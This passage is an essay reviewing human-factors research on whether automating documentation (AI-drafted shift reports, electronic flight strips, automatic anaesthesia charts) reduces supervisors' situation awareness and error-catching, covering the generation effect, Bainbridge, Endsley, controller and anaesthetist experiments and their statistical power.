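# Delegating documentation to AI and the situation awareness of human supervisors

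## Why writing the record might help a supervisor notice errors

Factories, refineries and power stations that run day and night change crews at fixed hours. At each change, the outgoing supervisor leaves the next one an account, often called the shift log, of which machines stopped, which readings drifted and which repairs are still waiting for a part. A hypothetical supervisor wrote this log herself for years. Towards the end of each shift, she reviewed the past eight hours, partly from memory and partly from the screens, and decided what the incoming crew had to know. Her plant now has software that drafts the log with AI. She reads the draft, adds a remark and signs it.

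Vendors sell software that drafts the shift handover report. iFactory's *Manufacturing Shift Handover* describes an outgoing supervisor who "reviews and annotates the auto-generated report in under 5 minutes". The program takes the state of every machine from sensor data and adds open work orders, quality alerts and any anomalies the AI has detected. A competitor's page, Innovapptive's *Shift Handover Software*, advertises that the handover "assembles itself instead of being written from memory". An older sales pitch, from Wolters Kluwer (2021), instead favoured operators writing the log themselves. It pointed out that the whole crew relies on whoever keeps the logbook, which makes operators likely to take great care over their notes and to use them in their own work. None of these vendors provides measurements to support its claims.

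Similar changes are under way in other jobs where a supervisor is responsible for noticing and correcting an automated system's errors. These supervisors have long had logs, which are automatic records of events as they occur, such as a temperature chart. AI has begun to write the reports, which are composed accounts of what happened. (The shift log, despite its name, is a report.) Some AI systems also write the reports on their own work. Composing the report may have kept supervisors informed, in which case those who stop may miss errors they would once have caught. On the other hand, the supervisor has half an hour back, which she could spend watching the plant, and the AI's report may be fuller than hers was.

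### Situation awareness and how to measure it

What the supervisor might lose is situation awareness: her grasp of what is happening in a changing process, what it means and what will happen next. The definition comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels. Perception is taking in the facts, for instance that an oven reads 212 degrees. Comprehension is knowing what they amount to: 212 is high for this product, and the cooling valve is not responding. Projection is seeing where they lead, in this case to a spoiled batch about twenty minutes into the next shift. A person can have the first level without the other two, and a reader of somebody else's report is at particular risk of that, since the facts are on the page and the rest she has to work out. (Papers on AI safety often use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such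 as whether it is undergoing a test. That is a different subject.)

Endsley also devised one of the two usual measures, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks questions at all three levels, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The other measure, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the work running and the displays in view. The experimenter asks a question and times the answer, on the theory that a person who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look for it. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 air traffic controllers with both SAGAT and a tool of their own, which drew its questions from the controllers' operational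 systems and scored speed and accuracy.

Each method has a drawback. Freezing the task interrupts the work, and asking questions during it can draw people's attention to something they were neglecting. The choice of method could also decide the result for a supervisor who has stopped writing. If she remembers little but has a good AI-written report open beside her, she will score worse when the screens are blanked than when she can still look at the information. Which test is fairer depends on the job. A pilot in an emergency has no time to look things up, but a supervisor about to sign a report usually does.

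### What people remember of what they write

The most familiar reason to think that writing helps is the generation effect, which is that people remember material they produced better than material they only read. The classic demonstration is *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978). Some earlier experiments had let people make up their own responses, which might have been easy to remember for reasons unrelated to producing them, so Slamecka and Graf fixed the answers in advance. In their first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 100 cards. One group read complete pairs of words aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other group saw "rapid", the letter f and a rule, in this case to give a synonym, and had to think of "fast" before saying both words. Everyone then tried to pick out the second words from among incorrect alternatives. The students who had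 produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. The advantage did not depend on which of five rules they followed, or on whether they had four seconds per card or as long as they liked.

In a second experiment, 12 students each did both tasks, and knowing that a test was coming made no difference. This matters for the analogy with work because people don't write shift reports to prepare for a memory test.

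The third experiment is less encouraging. Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the cue words, which students had to read and use to produce the other words. Compared with reading both words, producing one improved students' recognition of that word but not of the cue. The benefit was less selective under cued recall, where people have to supply the word themselves. If this carries over to a plant, a supervisor who writes that pump 3 ran hot should remember pump 3, but writing may not help her remember the gauge beside it, which she checked and left out.

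A 2007 meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues estimated the generation effect at about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate size. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, pooled 310 experiments and estimated that people remember 58 per cent of what they generate and 48 per cent of what they read. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and when McCurdy and colleagues extrapolated to very large samples, the gap fell from ten percentage points to eight.

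Several conditions shrink it further, and some of them resemble a supervisor's situation:

- When the same people generate some items and read others, the gap is 14 points. When one group generates and another reads, it is seven. A supervisor who hands over the whole report is more like a member of the reading group, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.
- Memory for details that surround an item, such as where it appeared, improves by only about three points.
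- With lists of more than 50 items the gap is under six points, against twelve for lists of 25 or fewer.
- Material without meaning shows no effect. People remembered 44 per cent of nonsense words whether they had generated them or read them.

People also remember more when they have more freedom in what they generate. They remembered 64 per cent of the items when the task gave them the most freedom, and 53 per cent when a rule, a cue and some letters of the answer nearly determined it. Part of that difference may arise because people choose memorable words when left to themselves. Still, it suggests that a supervisor would remember less after filling in a form with boxes for pressure and temperature than after writing on a blank page headed "anything the next shift should know".

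Research on note-taking distinguishes the encoding function of notes, which is the benefit of making them, from their storage function, which is the benefit of consulting them later. Experimenters can separate the two by having some people take notes and then give them up, while others study notes they did not take. An AI-written report keeps the storage function and may well improve it, since a stoppage at three in the morning won't be left out because someone forgot it. It removes most of the encoding function, though not all, because a supervisor who annotates a draft still composes a line or two. Experiments have tested this trade-off fairly directly by giving students AI-written notes in place of their own.

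Handing over the report is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental work, such as storing a number in a phone. Offloading can help, because a supervisor who is writing a report is not looking at the plant. Memory experiments offer a faint parallel. McCurdy and colleagues examined a theory that producing a word uses up attention that would otherwise go to its surroundings. The theory did not hold in general, since producing a word slightly improved memory for its surroundings. But for visual details such as the colour of the print, people who had only read the word did about five points better. Whether the supervisor benefits overall depends on where her attention goes once she stops writing, which experiments with word lists cannot show.

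### The older worry about automation

Psychologists and engineers worried about how monitoring machines affects people long before AI could write reports. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks are difficult for someone who no longer runs the process.

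Monitoring requires vigilance, or sustained attention, which is usually measured by how many signals a person detects. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot had not known the engine was failing, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

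Taking over a process requires knowing its current state. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions she has already made, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has not had that time. In Endsley's terms, she lacks mainly comprehension and projection.

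Bainbridge also considered record-keeping as a remedy and dismissed it. She wrote that making the operator keep a log was a classic way to enforce attention to a steady process, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She gave no data for this, though it is easy to believe. It also fits the findings on memory, since copying a number off a dial is closer to Slamecka and Graf's reading condition than to their generating one. Her objection is much weaker against a report in which a supervisor has to decide what went wrong and explain it than against a table of readings.

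Endsley and her colleagues tested this general worry in experiments. They called an operator "out of the loop" when automation has removed her from direct control. One out-of-the-loop role that Kaber and Endsley describe is the passive information processor, who observes another controller's actions, tries to understand them, and accepts or rejects them. That is a fair description of someone approving an AI's report, except that she approves an account of actions she may never have seen.

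In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how this role affects people. Their participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions by applying rules. The experimenters varied how much of the deciding the program did, from none to all, and then had it fail. People who had been relying on the automation were then slower to decide on their own, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. These participants had taken in the basic facts about as well as those who had worked without help, but they understood less of what the facts meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

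This is probably the best early evidence for the worry about AI-written reports, but it is indirect. The expert system in the experiment took over the decision, and nobody wrote a record or stopped writing one. The result applies to reports only if writing one involves similar active processing, and only if the supervisor has no other active part in the work. Someone who still runs the machines but no longer describes them is in a much better position to notice errors than someone who does neither.

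*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have lower situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they must. The natural response is partial automation, which keeps the person somewhat involved. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed.

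Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for contrary evidence, can also keep a supervisor from noticing errors. It leads people to overlook problems the system did not flag, or to follow wrong recommendations despite other information that contradicts them. The NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* notes that organisations introduced automated decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing human error, so these mistakes work against the aids' purpose. An AI-written shift report invites both mistakes, and the first is harder to guard against because a supervisor must rely on her own knowledge to notice an omitted fault, while a false statement is there for her to question.

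### From writing to catching errors

The argument for having supervisors write the record themselves combines three claims: writing builds memory, memory supports situation awareness, and situation awareness helps people catch errors. Each claim has some evidence, but it comes from different experiments on different tasks, and evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

The evidence that writing builds memory is strong but narrow. It comes mostly from students remembering words, often within minutes. A shift report is longer and more meaningful than a list of words, and these two differences change the size of the effect in opposite directions. The writer may also have learned most of what she knows by running the process, in which case writing adds little. The dispute over whether air traffic controllers needed to keep writing on paper flight strips centred on this possibility.

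Memory is only part of situation awareness. A supervisor may correctly remember that a tank was 70 per cent full at ten o'clock and still be wrong about its level at noon. To know where the level is heading, she has to relate several readings to each other and to the plant's intended operation, which is much closer to the predictions and decisions Bainbridge describes than to remembering a list of items. Writing a good report might make her do this, but a test of memory alone would not show whether she had. Where the displays stay available, a person can also answer a question about the present state correctly while remembering very little. Supervisors who understand the process well presumably write better reports, so a correlation between understanding and report quality would not show that writing the reports caused the understanding.

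Experiments that measured both awareness and performance have not clearly shown that awareness helps people catch errors, even though this looks like the safest step in the argument. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found higher awareness when the computer took over the choice between options, but performance improved only slightly. Willems and Heiney found nearly the reverse. More automation lowered the controllers' situation awareness overall, but where expert observers saw a difference in how well the controllers worked, they favoured the more automated conditions. One explanation is that automation does part of the job, so a person with a poor grasp of the situation can still get good results until the automation is wrong. Ordinary performance is therefore a weak measure of the ability to catch errors.

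A supervisor needs more than awareness to catch an error. She must know what the correct behaviour would have been, the error must leave some sign that she can see, and she must be willing to act on her doubt, which automation bias can weaken. Bainbridge thought the first requirement strictly impossible to meet when a computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can follow; an operator can then judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. Suppose the AI's report leaves out a sticking valve. A supervisor who heard the valve as she walked past may catch the omission even if she has not written a report in a year. One who spent the shift in an office, and would have written her own report from the same sensor data, may miss it.

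A direct test would compare two groups of supervisors with the same access to a process, one writing the report and the other approving a report written by an AI. Researchers would introduce faults that the AI mishandles and count how many each group catches.

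## Air traffic controllers who stopped writing on flight strips

For decades, air traffic controllers kept a handwritten record of each flight on slips of paper called flight progress strips. By the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to replace the paper with electronic displays, and some specialists feared that controllers would then understand the traffic less well. Researchers tested this by having people direct simulated traffic with less writing or none. In every test the participants still directed the aircraft themselves, so the results show the effects of giving up only the record-keeping.

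Most of these studies concern en route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Each controller or small team is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector. *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994) describes how the strips worked. Before a flight reached the sector, a computer printed a strip from its flight plan, with up to 31 pieces of data such as the call sign, aircraft type, assigned altitude and route. The strip sat in a plastic holder in a rack beside the radar screen, usually in order of arrival time. Once the aircraft entered the sector, the controller moved its strip to the active part of the rack and began writing on it. If she told the pilot to descend, she crossed out the old altitude and wrote the new one underneath. She could reorder the strips as the traffic changed, or tilt one out of line as a reminder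 that the flight still needed something. Some of the writing was compulsory, because the strip was also a legal record.

A controller marks a flight strip as events occur but composes very little, so the strip is neither a log nor quite a report. Because she composes so little, the strip resembles the table of readings that Bainbridge thought an operator could fill in without noticing the numbers.

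### Hopkin's argument

Air traffic controllers talk about keeping "the picture", which is roughly what psychologists call situation awareness. V. David Hopkin, a psychologist who published much of his work through the Royal Air Force Institute of Aviation Medicine, argued that writing on flight strips and moving them around kept the picture in controllers' memory, even though they were not trying to memorise anything. In his example, a controller who tilted a strip could more easily recall why she had done so and what remained to be done, because she had chosen to tilt it. Hopkin expected that if a computer arranged and updated the strips for her, her memory would suffer, then her situation awareness, and eventually her control of the traffic.

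Vortac and colleagues set out several ways that handling flight strips could help controllers. One was the generation effect, and another was that finding the right place for a strip makes a controller notice how flights relate to each other, for instance that two are heading for the same airport. A third was that a heavily marked strip looks different from its neighbours, which makes it easier to find. The first two are encoding functions. The third is a storage function, and a controller could benefit from it even if somebody else had made the marks.

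When researchers interviewed 170 controllers around the United States, the three memory aids the controllers used most were arranging, tilting and marking strips. But half of them said they used strips much less, or not at all, when they were very busy. This is a problem for Hopkin's argument, because controllers have the most to remember when they are busy.

### The tests

In the first experiment, reported in *Preliminary Studies of Planning and Flight Strip Use*, Zingale, Gromelski and Stein (1992) trained 13 aviation students on TRACON II, an air traffic control game for personal computers. They planned to compare two sessions, one without writing and a later one in which the students wrote each command on a paper strip. But several students misunderstood the instructions and wrote down their commands in the first session too, so the researchers had to discard it and had nothing to compare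 the second session with.

After 13 minutes of controlling traffic in the game, the students handed in their strips and tried to list every command they had given. Some remembered none, and the best remembered 81 per cent. Students who had written more remembered more, with a strong correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). But the correlation between remembering commands and doing well in the game was even stronger, at 0.95. Students who found the game easy may have had time to write and attention to spare for remembering. One student who wrote down about a quarter of his commands had a crash, remembered none of them and gave his workload the highest possible rating. It seems likelier that he was overwhelmed than that writing more would have helped.

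Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues (1993), in *Influence of Individual Experience and Flight Strips*, had eight current or former controllers play two sessions of an air traffic control game. In one session they wrote on the strips, and in the other they could read and rearrange them but not write. Half the controllers wrote in the first session and half in the second. Twice in each session, the experimenters paused the game, covered the screen and took the strips away. The controllers then marked the position of every aircraft on a map and reported the last command they had given it, much as in Endsley's SAGAT. Neither their situation awareness nor their control of the traffic differed significantly between the two sessions.

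The details of this experiment are less reassuring than the overall result. The controllers wrote down fewer than half of their commands, but they recorded 89 per cent of their altitude changes. The screen showed an aircraft's current altitude and whether it was climbing or descending, but not the altitude it had been told to reach, so the controller had to write that down or remember it. When the last command was a change of altitude, controllers recalled it 73 per cent of the time if they had been writing and 56 per cent if they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it rested on very few commands, so the experiment was least conclusive about the information for which controllers relied on writing.

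Video game experience also seemed to matter. Controllers who had played little had better situation awareness when they wrote, while those who had played more did equally well either way. With only eight controllers, split into two groups after the fact, this difference could easily be chance. In preliminary tests with people who were not controllers, eight aviation students had better situation awareness when they wrote, but seven FAA employees had worse. The employees had compressed their training into two days and seemed unable to control the traffic and take notes at the same time.

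Vortac and colleagues used a realistic simulator and a harsher restriction. They randomly divided 20 FAA Academy instructors, all experienced en route controllers, into two groups of ten. One group used strips normally. For the other, the researchers glued the strip holders together, forbade any touching or writing, and printed only four of the usual 31 pieces of data. These instructors could still call up the complete flight plan on a computer.

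Sixteen minutes into one exercise, the researchers stopped the simulation and tested the instructors' memory. Those who had not touched their strips placed 44 per cent of the aircraft on a map with the correct call sign, compared with 30 per cent for those who had used strips normally. The difference was not significant, but it was the opposite of what Hopkin had predicted. Neither group remembered much of what was on the strips. When given a call sign, both groups recalled the altitude at which the aircraft had entered the sector only about a quarter of the time.

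The researchers also tested whether the instructors remembered to do things later. Three times, a pilot made a request before the aircraft had reached the sector, when the instructor did not yet have the authority to grant it. The instructor had to ask the pilot to stand by, then remember to return to the request. The instructors who could not touch their strips remembered more of the requests and tended to grant them sooner, even though a tilted or annotated strip seems like an ideal reminder.

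Vortac and colleagues suggested that keeping up the strips had taken attention away from the traffic, and that instructors without this task could look further ahead. They doubted that a lighter workload was the whole explanation, because it should also have made those instructors answer the telephone faster, and it did not.

There were two signs of possible harm. At the end of the first exercise, the restricted group had on average 1.1 more route changes still to make than the normal group. In the second exercise, the researchers asked everyone to draw the path they expected each aircraft to take over the next ten minutes. The restricted group had foreseen 80 per cent of the turns they went on to order, compared with 52 per cent for the normal group, which may reflect better planning. But the normal group also turned 13 of the 20 aircraft for which they had planned no turn, while the restricted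 group turned 4 of 17. Vortac and colleagues acknowledged that the instructors with normal strips may have been quicker to notice that a route needed correcting. That possibility matters more than the recall scores for a supervisor whose job is to catch errors.

Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996), in *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, went further and removed the strips altogether. Twenty controllers at the FAA's Atlanta centre each worked two 25-minute simulations of a sector they knew. They had strips in one and only a notepad in the other. The researchers did not test memory, but they recorded closely what the controllers did:

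| | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Minutes spent watching the radar | 14.2 | 19.0 |
| Seconds taken to grant a pilot's request | 24 | 35 |

An expert observer saw no significant difference in how well the controllers worked in the two conditions. On her form's item about maintaining awareness, she rated 15 of the 20 controllers satisfactory in both. The controllers did not feel that their workload changed either. They wrote very little on the notepads, and four wrote nothing.

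In Atlanta, controllers without strips were slower to grant requests, whereas the instructors who could not touch their strips had tended to be faster. The Atlanta controllers could grant a request straight away if they had the flight's details, but without strips they had to look those details up. The instructors could still read their strips, and their difficulty was remembering a request until they could act on it. The delay in Atlanta therefore probably came from losing the information stored on the strips, and is not evidence that controllers need to do the writing.

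*Reduced Posting and Marking of Flight Progress Strips* (Truitt, Durso and colleagues, 2000) tested a milder change that the FAA was considering. A new workstation with less room for strips was about to reach the en route centres. Under the proposed procedure, a controller could discard a strip once she had the aircraft on radar and was in contact with the pilot. She also no longer had to write down anything recorded elsewhere, such as information she had typed into the computer. Forty-eight controllers, half from the Cleveland centre and half from Jacksonville, each worked one 30-minute simulation under the normal rules and one under the new ones. Some worked alone and others in teams, and the simulations covered high- and low-altitude sectors.

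The controllers kept fewer strips and marked them less. Truitt and colleagues found no harm to their performance, workload or communication within teams, and most of the controllers preferred the new procedure. The controllers also briefed a colleague as if handing over the sector, the closest task in these studies to a factory shift handover. Their briefings were no worse under the new procedure. Vortac and colleagues had found similar results. The instructors who could not write covered 80 per cent of the required points about traffic, against 74 per cent for the others.

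Two features of the Truitt study weaken it as a test of Hopkin's argument. Writing was optional, so controllers could keep the strips and notes they found most useful. The study also had too few participants to balance the order of the two procedures, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

### Why the writing may have added so little

Truitt and colleagues offered three explanations, which are compatible with each other. The first is that controlling traffic already supplies the memory. A controller works out where an aircraft should go, gives the instruction aloud, listens to the pilot repeat it and watches the result on the radar. By the time she writes the new altitude on a strip, she has already processed it several times. Experts also remember information from their own field better than novices do, so they have less to gain from a memory aid. (Researchers who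 studied anaesthetists found a similar absence of harm, and the same explanation may apply.)

The controllers in the 1993 experiment played a game in which they had to type their commands instead of speaking to pilots, and they said they remembered call signs less well than they did at work. They recalled 82 per cent of the call signs on average, and one controller recalled only 20 per cent. This suggests that talking to pilots may do more for a controller's memory than writing on the strips, but it is only a hint, because nobody directly compared typing with speaking.

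The second explanation is that controllers remember the gist of a situation, not the exact figures. A controller may know that two aircraft will cross safely without remembering the altitude at which either entered the sector. The poor recall of both groups in the Vortac experiment supports this. Truitt and colleagues also cited a 1998 experiment by Gronlund and others, in which controllers remembered important aircraft better, but communicating more with a pilot did not improve their memory of the aircraft. This complicates the first explanation, because it suggests that memory depends on judging an aircraft important rather than on merely doing more with it.

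The third explanation is that strips mainly help controllers retrieve information. This fits the Atlanta results best, because controllers who lost their strips looked up nearly four times as many flight plans, and most of them hardly wrote on the notepad.

The first explanation is the most important for people who supervise AI, and it limits how far these studies apply to them. A controller who stops writing still makes every decision about the traffic, but the supervisor of an automated plant makes few decisions about the process. If she stops writing, she may have nothing else to help her remember it.

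### Objections to the null results

Most of these experiments were small. A study with ten people in each group would detect an average-sized generation effect only about one time in seven, so Vortac and colleagues could have missed a loss of recall. The best evidence against a loss is that most of the differences in recall favored not writing. A larger sample might have confirmed a benefit from not writing as easily as a loss. Their result for the pilots' requests is harder to dismiss because it was statistically significant despite the small groups.

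The simulations lasted half an hour or less. This could have hidden harm from giving up strips, since a controller's grasp of the traffic might fade over a long shift, or over years without practice. It could also have exaggerated the harm, because people who had always used strips had hardly any time to develop other habits. All the working controllers had learned their skills in a system that used paper, so the experiments cannot show whether someone who trains without strips will develop the same grasp of the traffic. Albright and colleagues called for research on the longer-term effects.

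More seriously, none of the researchers counted how many errors controllers caught with and without writing. Vortac and colleagues pointed out that serious mistakes are extremely rare in air traffic control, so they measured memory and attention as well as performance. Truitt and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their simulations included events that called for a strip, such as an aircraft flying at the wrong altitude for its direction, and an expert judged how the controllers handled them. But they found no harm to performance overall, which doesn't show how often controllers caught the error. The controllers were also actively directing the traffic that contained the error, not checking decisions made by an automated system.

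Controllers' own testimony also seems to contradict the experiments. In *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2001) had experts observe about 220 hours of live traffic at five en route facilities. They identified a set of markings that controllers made often and considered important. The controllers believed these markings helped them store information outside their heads and communicate it to colleagues.

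This deserves some weight because the observers watched real work rather than a half-hour exercise. However, nobody in the study stopped marking, so it cannot show what would happen if controllers did. People can also misjudge their own work. In Atlanta, several controllers thought they had spent less time watching the radar when they had no strips, although stopwatch timings showed that they had spent nearly five minutes more. The benefits that controllers described also differ from the one Hopkin had in mind. They described cognitive offloading, which helps because the controller or a colleague can look at the note later. An electronic display with the same information could do that without anyone writing by hand.

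### After paper

As of 2026, en route controllers in the United States work largely without paper strips. Airport towers have been slower to change, and the FAA was still installing electronic strips in them in the mid-2020s. The FAA had other reasons for the switch, including the shortage of space at the new workstations, so the switch does not prove that the experimenters were right. The later field observations did not overturn the experiments either. The evidence still suggests that experienced controllers can give up most of the writing without obvious harm, provided that they keep directing the traffic and can easily look up the information that used to be on the strips.

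The second condition depends on the computer. In *Strip Marking*, an undated blog post, a retired controller who learned the craft in 1968 recalls using strips as notepads and argues that the old skill should still matter, citing an incident in which a computer lost flight data. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a situation the experiments left out. The controllers in Atlanta managed without strips because they could call up a flight plan whenever they needed one. None of the researchers switched off that access to see how much of the traffic the controllers could still account for.

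## Anaesthetists whose charts were filled in automatically

An anaesthetist keeps a patient unconscious and stable during an operation. For most of the twentieth century, anaesthetists also charted the patient's condition by hand. When hospitals began to buy computers that filled in much of the chart, anaesthetists, like air traffic controllers, argued over whether people would stop noticing what they no longer wrote down. The researchers who tested this also left people in charge. With or without the computer, the anaesthetist stayed with the patient, watched the monitors and gave the drugs.

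### The chart and the system that replaced part of it

Zeitlin's *History of Anesthesia Records* traces the chart to E. A. Codman and Harvey Cushing, who gave ether as trainees at Massachusetts General Hospital in the 1890s, when many patients died of it. Even then, critics thought that too elaborate a record would distract the anaesthetist from the patient. Cushing disagreed: "I feel most emphatically that it keeps his mind on his job."

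The quotation comes from a history of the dispute in *Anesthesia Recordkeeping* (Davis, 2011), a doctoral thesis by an American nurse anaesthetist. Davis describes a paper chart on which anaesthetists wrote down heart rate and blood pressure every five minutes, and the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and the pressure in the airway every fifteen. They also noted drugs, fluids and events. The five-minute interval dates from when anaesthetists had to measure heart rate and blood pressure themselves and had little room on the page.

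An anaesthesia information management system copies readings from the monitors into an electronic record, in some cases every six seconds. The anaesthetist still types in fluids, events and remarks.

In a 1986 letter to *Anesthesiology*, an anaesthetist called Noel attacked automatic charting and defended the encoding function of writing by hand. Noel thought that writing the chart forced anaesthetists to be aware of how a case was developing, and that with a machine the data could reach the chart "without ever passing through the consciousness of the anesthesiologist". Sarnat (1986) replied in *Do not fear computerized anesthesia records* that a handwritten chart does not force anyone to pay attention. Sarnat recommended cognitive offloading, saying that the computer would free anaesthetists from "the tyranny of recording already-acquired data by hand".

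### What the early experiments asked people to notice

One early study suggested harm, but from automatic blood pressure cuffs rather than automatic charts. In 1986 Kay and Neal blocked the earpieces that trainee anaesthetists used to listen to their patients. Trainees who took blood pressure by hand noticed the blockage after 58 seconds on average, and those with an automatic cuff after 108. Trainees with the automatic cuff were also less likely to be using an earpiece at all (24 per cent, against 65 per cent). The delay probably came from losing the contact with the patient that taking blood pressure by hand had provided, rather than from writing less.

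Later researchers kept the same monitors and changed only how records were kept. Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time*, filmed anaesthetists during 66 operations, 37 with handwritten charts and 29 with an automatic record keeper. In 55 of the operations, a doctor walked in unannounced and asked the anaesthetist to turn away from the monitors and recall the current values of eight measurements, including blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Anaesthetists with the automatic system got 11.6 per cent of the values wrong, compared with 8.1 per cent for those who wrote by hand. The difference was in the direction Noel had feared, but it was not statistically significant.

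Yablok, one of Allard's co-authors, had reported a similar recall test with twelve anaesthesia staff in 1990. In more than a fifth of the cases with automatic records, they could not give the value of at least one measurement. Davis does not give the same figure for the handwritten cases, so the result is little evidence of how writing affects recall.

The automatic system didn't save much time either. Record-keeping took 12.4 per cent of the case with it and 14.1 per cent without it, and this difference was also not significant. Allard and colleagues suspected that anaesthetists spent the time they saved struggling with a badly designed interface. If so, this was a poor test of Sarnat's hope, because the anaesthetists had little extra time for the patient.

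Robert Loeb, an anaesthetist in California, objected that tests like these measure memory more than vigilance. In his own experiment, nine trainees watched for a change in an extra number displayed among the patient's readings during 18 operations. They kept the chart themselves in some operations, and a second anaesthetist kept it in others. The trainees noticed the change about as often and as quickly either way.

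Woods, Cook and Billings (1995), in *The impact of technology on physician cognition and performance*, doubted that this showed much about computers. They argued that a human scribe is another member of the team, whereas automated systems often give poor feedback about what they are doing and need attention at the busiest moments. They also thought that watching for the number might have been too easy a task to show whether keeping the chart used up attention.

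Loeb acknowledged another weakness in the study, that the trainees had no medical reason to watch a meaningless number. In a follow-up described in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (Loeb, 1995), ten trainees watched for either a "10" on a meaningless display or an absurd systolic blood pressure of "444". How fast they spotted the "10" was related to how much they watched the monitors, while how fast they spotted the "444" was related to their workload. The choice of signal therefore affects what a vigilance test measures, and Loeb concluded that a clinically relevant one may be better. An earlier study by Loeb found that trainees usually looked at the monitors several times before noticing an abnormal value.

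In the last of these experiments, reported in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*, Weinger, Herndon and Gaba studied trainees during 20 heart bypass operations, each randomly assigned an electronic or a handwritten record. The signal was a light beside the heart monitor, and the trainees responded to it about equally fast with both kinds of record, although they spent less time on record-keeping with the electronic one.

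The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) reported agreement within the profession that automatic records did not harm vigilance. This was a confident conclusion to draw from a few small experiments, most of which used signals that anaesthetists would never need to notice in their work.

### The Hong Kong simulation

Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, used a more realistic signal and also measured situation awareness. They randomly assigned ten anaesthetists at a Hong Kong hospital to automatic records and ten to handwritten ones. Both groups averaged a little over three years' experience.

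Each anaesthetist took over from a senior colleague during a simulated below-knee amputation. The simulation took place in a real operating theatre, with a mechanical patient and hospital staff playing the surgeon and nurses. The case lasted 45 minutes and was mostly uneventful, but in the middle the patient reacted to the pain of the tourniquet. The surgeon released the tourniquet, and the patient bled.

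A nurse made six noises with the suction tube at set times to test vigilance. Anaesthetists often take the sound of suction as a sign that the patient is losing blood, so they had reason to listen for it. An experimenter tested awareness by telephoning the anaesthetist nine times and asking a question while the displays stayed in view. Three questions were about facts, such as how much blood the patient had lost. Three were about explanations, such as the most likely cause of the low blood pressure, and three were about what would happen if the anaesthetist did nothing. The anaesthetists also rated their workload three times on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

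| | Automatic record | Handwritten record |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds detected (mean) | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Workload (mean) | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% |
| Share of working time spent on the record (mean) | 26.0% | 33.7% |

The last three differences were statistically significant. The least complete automatic record (93 per cent) was more complete than the best handwritten one (87 per cent). Tse and colleagues could not tell whether the anaesthetists spent the time they saved watching the patient.

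The matching medians are weak evidence that the two groups were equally aware. A score of 88.9 per cent is eight questions out of nine, which leaves little room for one group to do better than the other. Tse and colleagues scored whether an answer was right but not how long it took, so an anaesthetist who had to search the displays got the same mark as one who already knew. They calculated that their experiment had a 13 per cent chance of detecting the small difference that seemed to be emerging, and called the result inconclusive.

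They were less cautious about vigilance, concluding that the automatic system reduced workload "without compromising vigilance", although the vigilance test had the same 20 participants.

### How large a loss the experiment could have missed

An experiment's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 per cent. Power depends on the size of the difference, how much individuals vary and how many take part. Vigilance scores in the Hong Kong experiment varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points in each group.

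With ten people per group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 32 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 14 points. This is roughly how far apart the averages would typically fall by luck if the record made no difference at all. Tse and colleagues looked only for a loss of vigilance, not a gain, and in such a one-sided test the gap has to exceed about 1.64 standard errors to count as significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The total is about 2.5 standard errors, which comes to roughly 36 percentage points, or 1.1 standard deviations. (Correcting for the small groups raises it to nearly 1.2.)

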